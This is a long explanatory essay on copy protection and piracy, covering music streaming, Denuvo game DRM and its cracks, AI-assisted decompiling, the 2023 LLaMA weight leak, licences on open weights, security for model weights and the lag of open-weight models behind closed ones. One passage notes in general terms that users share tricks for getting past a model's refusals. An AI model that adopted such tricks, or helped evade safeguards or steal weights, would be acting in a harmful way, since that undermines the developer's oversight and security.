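American revenue from recorded music fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in 2014 and 2015, according to the industry's trade association. It then grew to $17.7 billion in 2024, which is about two thirds of the 1999 figure after inflation.

The record companies defeated Napster in 2001 and began suing individuals in 2003, but revenue kept falling for another decade, so the lawsuits do not explain the timing of its recovery. Stricter enforcement can raise sales for a while. *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) compares Sweden with Norway and Finland to measure the effect of an April 2009 law that made Swedish file sharers easier to identify. Internet traffic fell by 16 percent and music sales rose by 36 percent in the first six months, but the effects almost disappeared afterwards, probably because the authorities barely enforced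 the law. A French law that threatened repeat offenders with disconnection also seems to have raised sales on iTunes by more than 20 percent. People evidently respond to a credible risk of punishment. Copyright law also had an indirect effect that is harder to measure, since without it streaming services would not have had to pay the record companies for licences.

Low prices are a better but incomplete explanation. iTunes was easy to use and sold songs for just 99 cents, yet music revenue fell throughout its best years, partly because customers could now buy one song instead of a whole album. Subscriptions solved this problem by charging the same amount however many songs a customer wanted. Spotify kept its American price at $9.99 a month from 2011 to 2023, so it got cheaper every year after inflation.

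But Spotify also offered a free version with advertising, and pirated music was still available. If price were all that mattered, hardly anyone would have subscribed, yet in 2024 paid subscriptions brought in about two thirds of American recorded music revenue. Subscribers paid for the convenience of avoiding advertisements, choosing any song at once and keeping music on their phones.

The gain was slow to appear because streaming replaced purchases as well as piracy. *As Streaming Reaches Flood Stage* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2018) found that streaming reduced piracy, but estimated that every 137 streams on Spotify also replaced one sale of a song. The industry earned about 82 cents from such a sale and about 96 cents from the streams, so it roughly broke even. Revenue grew strongly only once tens of millions of people were paying every month, including many who had bought little music before.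 Convenience at a moderate price probably caused most of this growth, which did not depend on any technical barrier to copying.

### Denuvo and the value of a delay

Game publishers kept copy protection, and some evidence supports that decision. A game typically earns most of its money in the weeks after release, so protection that eventually fails may still preserve most of the revenue. The best-known system for PC games is Denuvo, made by an Austrian company of the same name and first used in the football game *FIFA 15* in September 2014. Some players dislike it because they believe it makes games run worse. For years only a handful of people could remove it.

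William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated how Denuvo's copy protection affects game revenue in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, published online in 2024. He studied 86 games that used Denuvo and were released on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers seldom disclose weekly sales. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he estimated changes in sales from the number of new user reviews on Steam and, for single-player games, the average number of players.

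Volckmann then had to separate the effect of a crack (a version with the protection disabled) from the ordinary decline in a game's sales. Comparing cracked and uncracked games would mislead if crackers chose games that were selling unusually well or badly, so he checked whether a game's characteristics predicted how soon it was cracked. heise online's *Games* reports that price and user ratings did not, and TechSpot reports the same for popularity, genre and gameplay. Because the timing looked random, he could treat it as something like a natural experiment and attribute the difference in sales between cracked and uncracked games to the crack.

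WN Hub's *Study* (2024) reports that a game loses about 20 percent of its total revenue if crackers break its Denuvo copy protection in the first week, 5 percent if they break it after six weeks, and almost nothing after twelve.

Press reports of the study give several other percentages, which measure slightly different things. KitGuru's 19 percent is the average loss in each week after a crack appears. This fits the other figures. If a crack removes about a fifth of all later sales, a crack in the first week costs about a fifth of total revenue, and a 5 percent loss from a crack after six weeks implies that roughly a quarter of the revenue was still to come. HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* quotes the study's overall estimate that Denuvo protects a mean of 15 percent of total revenue and a median of 20 percent.

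These estimates come from indirect data. Every game in the sample used Denuvo, so the estimates leave out sales lost to customers who refuse to buy any game that has it. They also leave out the fees publishers pay for Denuvo. Still, a fifth of the revenue from a big release is a lot of money, and the result contradicts the Microsoft engineers' suggestion that sellers would probably do better without locks. Their argument was about whether copies eventually get out, but a game publisher needs only about three months of protection, and KitGuru reports that Denuvo usually lasted that long. In the earlier formula for the return on an enclosed product, the margin after the lag hardly matters for a game, because so little of its commercial life remains.

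Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, since removing it then costs them almost nothing and may attract buyers who dislike it. TechSpot says that Ubisoft, Electronic Arts and Square Enix remove it some months after release. According to KitGuru, most publishers take about a year to remove it.

### Release-day bypasses, a lawsuit and AI

Publishers can no longer count on the three months. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that pirates developed a new type of bypass at the end of 2025. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* reports that in early 2026 they were using it to play protected games on the day of release. On Volckmann's figures, a crack on the first day would wipe out nearly all of Denuvo's value. But this bypass requires players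 to switch off security features in Windows and give an anonymous hacker's software deep access to their computers. Many players are unwilling to do that, so the bypass probably costs publishers less than an ordinary crack would.

Ordinary cracks were also arriving faster. An anonymous cracker called voices38 released five in one day in September 2026. On 14 September Denuvo sued voices38 in California over 26 games, including *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Hogwarts Legacy*. Van der Sar believes this is Denuvo's first case against a cracker in an American court. Denuvo does not own the copyright in these games, so it could not sue for infringement. It relied on the DMCA, which lets anyone harmed by the breaking of a lock sue. Denuvo did not know who voices38 was, but it had identified accounts on Reddit, Discord and Steam that might lead to a name.

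The suit first affected another cracking group, DenuvOwO. Two weeks later, *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) reported that the group had announced it was stopping. Voices38 told followers that everything would continue as normal, and was still releasing cracks in October, according to *Voices38* (Frank, 2026). If only a few people can break a copy protection system, scaring off one group may give publishers useful time even though the system is no stronger.

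AI could make that expertise less scarce. During 2026 hobbyists began using models such as Anthropic's Claude to decompile games into code they could read and edit, which let them move console games to PC. Landymore (2026), in *Grand Theft Auto VI’s Publisher Deeply Concerned About Efforts Reverse Engineer Game*, says that this used to take years by hand and has become trivial. Decompiling a game is different from removing a lock, but it threatens a related barrier, because publishers often release a game on consoles first and sell the PC version later.

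Anthropic responded by instructing Claude not to recreate existing games. The Chinese games site 3DM's *AI收紧反编译限制 浏览器移植与游戏重制门槛陡增* (2026) dates the rule to 27 October, and says that Anthropic also blocked some automated decompiling and that OpenAI reportedly banned accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports that the restrictions also hindered legitimate developers. According to 3DM, some users switched to models they could run themselves, especially Chinese ones, which neither company's rules cover.

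*Grand Theft Auto VI* soon provided a test when it came out in November 2026 for consoles only. It took $3.79 billion almost immediately. Within days, a hacking group claimed to have leaked the Xbox version, and some hobbyists predicted a playable PC version within weeks. Strauss Zelnick, the chief executive of the game's publisher, Take-Two, said he did not see AI decompiling as a financial threat and expected it to be "manageable". Given the first week's sales, he may be right about this game even if the hobbyists succeed.

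### What the user of a hosted model receives

People who buy a DVD, buy a game protected by Denuvo or subscribe to Spotify all receive the work itself. Even a stream delivers the whole song to the listener's device, where someone can record it. Users of a hosted AI model receive only its answers, so they have no protected copy of the model whose protection they could bypass.

Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to works distributed to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and excluded military and industrial secrets. A closed model's weights are an industrial secret. But if they leak, as the weights of Meta's LLaMA did in 2023, or if the developer publishes them, the darknet argument applies in full. Anyone with a fast connection and a computer able to run the model can then get it, even if only one copy was released at first.

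The argument applies only partly to access through an API. Users can share a trick for getting past a model's refusals, as people shared DeCSS, but the owner can change the model or its filters for every user at once, whereas the studios could not change the millions of DVDs already sold. Users can also collect a model's answers for distillation, although the answers are not a copy of the model in the way that a pirated song is a copy of the original. But if a rival trains a model on them and publishes the new model's weights, nobody else has to repeat the process.

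## The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023

Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA on 24 February 2023, and within seven days anyone could download the weights. The four models ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (individual weights). According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), their small size would help researchers who lacked large computing budgets. Meta published the code but sent the weights only to people it approved, case by case, at universities, governments, civil society groups and industry laboratories. The licence forbade commercial use.

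### How the weights got out

Little is known about how carefully Meta checked the applicants. In a June 2023 letter, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called Meta's protections "seemingly minimal" and asked how many researchers it had approved and by what criteria. A developer known as shawwn, who helped spread the weights, thought Meta reviewed each applicant and then generated a personal download link. A personal link would help identify a leaker, but an approved researcher could still share the files.

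CyberScoop reported that someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan on 3 March. The link led to a torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another without a central server that could be shut down. Whoever made the torrent had accidentally included their own download link from Meta. Shawwn found it, downloaded the models directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second, and told others about it. Meta disabled the link within two hours. About ninety minutes later, shawwn had put a full copy on a hosting service that does not charge for downloads.

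Meta told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", but it stood by its way of sharing models (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). On 20 March its agents sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright notice against shawwn's repository, which held a script for downloading the weights. GitHub applied the notice (Meta, 2023) to the repository and all its copies, 403 in total, but the torrent stayed in circulation.

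### What people built with them

LLaMA was hard to use at first. It continued the user's text instead of answering questions, and many early users thought it was bad. Shawwn blamed the default settings in Meta's code, which let the model repeat itself endlessly, and got much better text after changing them.

Quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, then helped make the models usable on ordinary computers. The 65-billion-parameter model takes up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 33 gigabytes at 4 bits. Before the end of March, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had used 4-bit weights to run LLaMA on a MacBook at a practical speed.

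The other technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. A model's weights are arranged in large grids called matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in them. LoRA leaves the original matrix unchanged and learns a correction to it, the product of two much thinner matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has almost 17 million entries. If the thin matrices are 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, they have 65,536 entries in total, so LoRA trains 256 times fewer numbers. The developer Eric Wang used LoRA to reproduce Stanford's Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions, within hours on one gaming graphics card.

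Developers could also avoid Meta's licence by sharing only their changes to the weights. More cautious researchers consulted Meta first. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed their release with the company.

By mid-April, university groups and volunteers had built chatbots on LLaMA that came close to ChatGPT in some comparisons. Koala, from Berkeley, cost about $100 to train, and users preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference in more than half of the comparisons. But the comparisons were based on conversations, which are a poor test of harder work such as programming.

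### Meta's changes of policy

Meta was not selling LLaMA, so it lost no margin in the earlier formula. It also gained outside developers who improved software for its models without pay. In June 2023 VentureBeat described the company as increasing its commitment to open-source AI despite the senators' questions, and in July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and, with some exceptions, use commercially. The leak had shown how much demand there was, but it probably was not the only cause of the wider release, since Meta had also shared the weights of earlier models with researchers.

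In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Meta's commitment to open models weakened after Llama 4, which was released in April 2025 to a poor reception. According to Fortune (2026), the company later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise the model's benchmark scores. By then Llama also had strong open-weight competitors, including China's DeepSeek and Qwen. Meta spent heavily on hiring for a new Superintelligence Labs division, and in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which it kept on its own servers.

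Meta then partly reversed course again. In August 2026 it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop, and Zuckerberg wrote a 6,500-word essay in favour of American open-weight models. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. The result was Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), can run on two high-end Apple desktops with a terabyte of memory between them.

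The timing suggests a compromise between selling the model and giving it away. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about these releases, dates the launch of the hosted Muse Spark 1.2 to 5 August and that of its successor, Muse 1.3, to 2 September. Muse Spark Open appeared on 15 October. Meta was therefore the only company that could offer the model for ten weeks, and it gave the model away once it had a better one to sell. That autumn it also began selling a more capable model, Muse Wonder, through its API.

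### The "no moat" memo after three years

The leaked Google memo was a reaction to these weeks of rapid progress. Fortune (2023) reports that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, wrote the memo and that it circulated inside Google in early April 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and added that they disagreed with it.

Sernau was right that adapting a model would be cheap. Hobbyists and small firms now routinely fine-tune open-weight models, often with LoRA. He was also partly right that small, carefully chosen datasets, including the best answers from existing models, could replace much larger datasets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Its developers used distillation along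 with other methods.

He thought secrecy was already failing, because researchers kept leaving Google for its competitors. Laboratories have indeed copied each other quickly. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several others produced their own within months, some with several times less compute. But Epoch AI points out that the richest laboratories also gain ideas from others, because they can read everyone else's papers and hire their staff.

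Sernau's most important prediction about business was that people would not pay for a restricted model if free ones were "comparable in quality". Closed developers have earned more than Meta did from Llama, as Nolan notes. In November 2026 Anthropic was charging $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $40 per million of output for Claude Fable 5.2, although anyone could download Muse Spark Open. This does not strictly refute Sernau, because the free models were not as good. Where there are many adequate substitutes, prices have fallen, as he would have expected. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all charge $0.10 per million tokens of input for short requests to their smallest models, an eightieth of Fable 5.2's input price.

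Sernau's technical argument that free models would catch up was wrong. He thought that giant models were slowing Google down, and that developers could keep improving small ones by adding one cheap fine-tune to another without ever training from scratch. But developers of open-weight models kept training new and larger ones. Muse Spark Open has more than twelve times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA. Muse Glimmer is small, but Meta distilled it from the much larger Muse Spark. Epoch AI concludes that compute matters most at the frontier, and that laboratories with a tenth of the compute probably cannot make up the whole difference through better methods. It found that open-weight models had stayed a roughly constant interval behind the frontier, whereas Sernau had expected them to overtake closed models eventually.

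He called Google's and OpenAI's control over how people used their models "a fiction", because anyone with a forbidden purpose could use a free model instead. That is true for tasks free models can already do, but the owner of a better closed model can still refuse requests that no free model could carry out.

Sernau also called Meta the one clear winner, because outsiders were improving its models for free. Llama gave Meta influence over other developers, but they could easily switch models, and they moved to Qwen and DeepSeek when those improved.

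### Licences on released weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can only attach conditions to them. Llama 2's community licence let most businesses use the model for free, but a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needed Meta's permission. The licence also banned using Llama's outputs to improve competing language models. Meta dropped this ban in 2024 with Llama 3.1, and instead required developers who trained a model on Llama's outputs to put "Llama" at the start of its name. The licence text that CrowdStrike reproduces lets developers own the changes they make. ConductAtlas explains that if a user breaks any term of the Llama 3 licence, Meta can end it and require the user to delete every copy.

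The Chinese company Moonshot AI asked for much less when it released Kimi K2 in July 2025. It used the MIT licence, which normally requires little more than keeping a copyright notice, but added that any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". A large business that builds on Kimi, as the coding tool Cursor has done, therefore has to credit Moonshot but does not have to pay it.

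Other licences restrict what people may use a model for. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) gives the example of BLOOM, a research model whose licence prohibits uses such as surveillance and disinformation. Such licences are not open source under the usual definition, which forbids discriminating between fields of use. Most developers avoid these conditions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found permissive licences on 61.4 percent of the top 500 models, not counting Moonshot's modified licence as permissive.

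All these conditions are weaker if Henderson and Lemley are right that American copyright probably does not cover weights. An open-source licence permits what copyright would otherwise forbid, so without copyright nobody needs the licence. The conditions could then bind people only by contract, and a person who downloaded LLaMA from the torrent had not agreed to one.

European law may offer more protection. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* raises similar doubts about copyright, but points to a separate EU right that protects databases for 15 years. To claim it, a developer would have to show that training collects and organises existing information, since the courts do not count money spent on creating new data. The argument is untested, and the right belongs only to companies and individuals based in the EU, so France's Mistral could try to claim it but Meta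 could not.

Few enforcement efforts are on record, and most were legal notices. Meta's notice to GitHub worked because American law gives websites a strong reason to remove material when someone claims copyright in it, even if no court has decided that the copyright exists. In May 2026 a project called Heretic took down altered Llama models after a legal notice from Meta, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. Neither dispute produced a ruling on whether Meta owns the weights.

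### Could it happen to a closed model?

Meta lost control of LLaMA because it sent the weights to many outsiders. A closed model would leak only if an employee, a business partner or an intruder took the weights from the company's or a partner's servers.

Model weights have also leaked from smaller companies. In October 2022 intruders took image models from NovelAI, a start-up, and the files spread online. In January 2024 a version of an older Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. No theft of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google appears to have become public by late 2026.

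Intruders and insiders have also obtained AI companies' secrets other than model weights. In early 2023, someone broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of the company's technology, but did not reach the systems that held its models. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Secrets like these could help a rival train its own model, but the rival would still need the compute.

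*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, identified 38 kinds of attack. It sorted attackers into five groups, from amateurs to the most capable states, and defined a security level for each. The main difficulty it described is that the weights have to be on working computers whenever customers use the model, so a company cannot simply lock them away. The report recommended keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access and guarding against insiders. RAND judged that protection against the most capable states was not yet possible and would take years of work, with help from national security agencies.

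Developers have since adopted parts of this framework. Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* in February 2025 to recommend security levels based on RAND's. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4, partly by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the files are so large, this limit gives the company much longer to notice a theft. A one-terabyte model would take about 76 minutes to copy at the speed shawwn got from Meta's server, but almost 12 days at one megabyte a second.

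Public evidence is a better guide to leaks than to theft. Someone who posts weights on 4chan wants people to find them, but a government that stole a model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret. It would need powerful computers to run the model, and would have to steal again to keep up with new releases. The owner might lose few customers to a secret theft, but it would defeat the purpose of keeping a dangerous model closed.

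## How closely open-weight models follow closed ones

The best open-weight models since LLaMA have come from developers who published the weights themselves, not from leaks, and each gave the owners of closed models a competitor that anyone could download. By late 2026, these open-weight models were about three months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the leading one, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Other methods give gaps of two to ten months, depending on the tests and dates they use.

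### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early version of o1, 130 days earlier. Anson Ho of Epoch AI cites an estimate that training R1 took about a tenth of the compute used to train o1, but the figure for o1 is speculative, and he thinks many claims exaggerated how cheap R1 was.

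R1's success encouraged other Chinese companies to publish their weights. Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists ten key open-weight releases from R1 to August 2026. Five Chinese companies made nine of them, and the only American entry is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

The leading open-weight model changed often. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it appeared in November 2025. By June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook it a month later, and Kimi K3.1 Pro replaced K3 in November 2026.

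Raschka compared releases over time using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high.

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
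| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

These figures show no steady trend. K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag, but Llama 3.1 came almost as close more than two years earlier.

### How to measure the lag

A lag measured on release day understates how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither the model nor its score had changed.

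Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day in a period. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also combines many benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 ECI points, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points.

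The change from three months to four may not mean much. Epoch gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points for the later gap, so it could be as small as the earlier one. The scale also changes, because Epoch recalculates old scores as new test results arrive. For example, the score for o3 rose from about 144 to 147 between the two estimates.

Epoch's rule for catching up is generous. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test this, it recalculates the index many times from random samples of the results, and counts the open-weight model as level if it scores higher at least 5 percent of the time. If Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag in 2026 would be six months.

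A lag in months can also be converted into a difference in ability. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits a trend to METR's data and finds that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind. On the same fit, the task length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so it grows by a factor of about 1.74 (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)) in 4.4 months. When an open-weight model can manage a four-hour task, the best closed model can therefore manage one of about seven hours.

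Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, also finds that task length is doubling faster for open-weight models than for closed ones, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in less than a year, but the other measures give little reason to expect that.

### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch scored it at 151.60. That is above the 150.00 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, but below the 153.45 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. Closed models had therefore passed K2.6's level 153 days, or about five months, before its release.

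This is a backward-looking lag, which measures how long ago closed models were as good as a given open-weight model. A forward-looking lag measures how long a given closed model stays ahead of open-weight ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came within 0.06 points of GPT-5 in early April 2026, and K2.6 passed GPT-5 on 20 April, 256 days (almost eight and a half months) after GPT-5's release.

The two answers differ because closed models improve in jumps. K2.6 scored just above GPT-5 and just below Gemini 3 Pro, but those two models came out more than three months apart. K2.6's score is also uncertain by several points. On Epoch's generous rule, K2.6 might count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, putting its lag under five months.

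The earlier formula for an owner's return should use the forward-looking lag. With the invented figures used there, an owner would gain $200 million by staying ahead for five months and $1.6 billion by staying ahead for eight and a half months. A closed model may therefore have more than four months to earn back its cost, even if the average backward-looking lag is four months.

But the forward-looking lag can't be measured for the newest closed models, because no open-weight model has matched them yet. It also ignores competition from other closed models. Gemini 3 Pro passed GPT-5 after only 103 days, so Google was a competitive threat to OpenAI long before Moonshot was.

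### Public tests, private tests and unreleased models

Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, probably because their developers fit them more closely to public benchmarks. Public test questions may get into the training data by accident, or developers may keep adjusting a model until its scores on well-known benchmarks rise.

A 2026 comparison of nine public and eight private benchmarks suggests that open-weight models are much further behind closed ones on the private tests. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score, such as 50 or 55 percent, and an open-weight model doing the same. The lag was four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. On both, it was shortest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

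The figure from private tests may be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some of the tests were also not fully private, and closed developers had more opportunity to see them.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI avoided the hosting problem by downloading the weights and running the model on its own cloud servers. It concluded that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, in December 2025.

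How GLM-5.2 compares with closed models depends heavily on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 91.4 percent, against 90.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test created by CAISI, the model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and CAISI then runs hidden checks on the result. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent on this test, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. Every model scored at least 95 percent on each of the three mathematics tests, so those tests hardly distinguish the models.

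CAISI combined these results using a statistical method that accounts for each task's difficulty. A model with a 400-point lead on its scale has ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has an even chance, a model 400 points ahead has odds of ten to one, or about a 91 percent chance.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on its private software test. Outsiders cannot repeat that test, and some readers may distrust a US agency's verdict on a Chinese model. However, CAISI described its settings in detail and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. In May, it had judged another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, more harshly, putting it about eight months behind the frontier, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek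 V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026).

Unreleased models are another reason to think the usual estimates are too low. Epoch notes that leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Raschka adds that they may have reached a given score privately before any public model did. In CAISI's tests, the top PortBench score came from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to vetted users.

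Safety measures can also lower the scores of commercially available models. When Moonshot tested Claude Fable 5 on a set of long software tasks, 35 percent of them triggered a fallback, in which another model takes over from Fable. Moonshot acknowledged that this may have reduced Fable's score. A customer with such a task may care only about the result, but the score is then a weaker measure of the gap between the underlying models.

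### Why closed models stay ahead, and why the lead stays short

Compute is the most obvious reason that closed models are still ahead. According to Ho, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Companies use most of this compute for experiments, so having less of it limits how many ideas a company can test, as well as how large a model it can train.

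Ho considered whether poorer companies could make up for this by inventing better methods. Scarcity gives them a reason to try, and DeepSeek developed techniques that made models cheaper to train and run. But Google and OpenAI produced many of the most important advances, including the basic design of modern language models and the first reasoning models. Some advances also help more when a company has more compute. The richer companies can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

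Copying other companies' methods is easier. Ho cites the rapid imitation of o1 and a small academic team that came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months.

Ho argues that even a company that understood a new closed model's methods on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leading models would keep improving in the meantime. He also notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of research.

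Ho thinks a third method, distillation, helps poorer companies most. He guesses that it could cut the compute they need by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude.

Epoch's estimates suggest that a company can nearly match an earlier model with much less compute. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute OpenAI probably used for GPT-5, and the model scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. It also scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, which took roughly 86 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and Ho thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size.

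Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a poorer company can eventually reach it. By then, a richer company has usually applied the same methods with ten times the compute and reached a higher one. This explains why there is a lag, but not why it is so short. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level halves about every eight months. At that rate, a company with a tenth of the compute would be more than two years behind. Copying and distillation probably explain much of why the actual lag is shorter.

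A new method can also shorten the lag suddenly. The first reasoning models improved greatly through a type of training that was still fairly cheap, so DeepSeek could catch up before OpenAI had time to use its larger budget. Ho accepts that another such breakthrough might let a poorer company reach the frontier, and he describes his evidence as limited.

He did not expect the gap between American and Chinese companies to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies were building enormous data centres while export controls kept the best chips out of China. He quoted Tang Jie of Z.ai, who thought the gap might be widening. American companies can also use their best models to speed up their research. But Chinese companies can rent computers abroad or smuggle chips, and China may make better chips itself in the longer run.

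Kimi K3.1 Pro, released six months after Ho's analysis, was closer to the frontier than he might have expected. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with far more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text and shapes it for reasoning, coding and other tasks. Moonshot therefore did not have to train a new model from scratch. It covered 131 days of frontier progress in the 100 days between releasing the two models' weights.

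### What happened when Moonshot published Kimi K3

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far. Moonshot admitted in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience". Axios warned in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that early benchmarks and demonstrations might exaggerate the model's reliability.

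Later tests supported most of the early enthusiasm. When Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, the model matched a score that closed models had first reached on 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. On 1 September, Mozilla put the best open-weight model five ECI points behind the best closed one, compared with Epoch's average gap of eight. CAISI also found K3 better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws.

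Few people could run Kimi K3. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). K3 divides much of its network into 896 parts called experts and uses only 16 at a time. This greatly reduces calculation, but a computer still needs enough memory for all 896. Moonshot AI recommended at least 64 AI chips working together to serve the model efficiently. Dell's page for the model lists one compatible server, built around Nvidia's B300 chips. Servers of that class cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

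Smaller models take longer to reach the same level. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single high-end gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Someone running a model at home may therefore be up to a year behind, even if a cloud company with the right machines is only three months behind.

Most people who wanted K3 rented it from one of those companies. On the day the weights came out, seven providers offered it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The release immediately gave customers a choice of supplier, but it did not lower the price at first.

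They needed the choice because Moonshot could not meet demand. Requests in the first 48 hours far exceeded its forecasts and nearly used up its computing capacity, according to TechNode (2026). Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions on 19 July, more than a week before anyone else could run the model.

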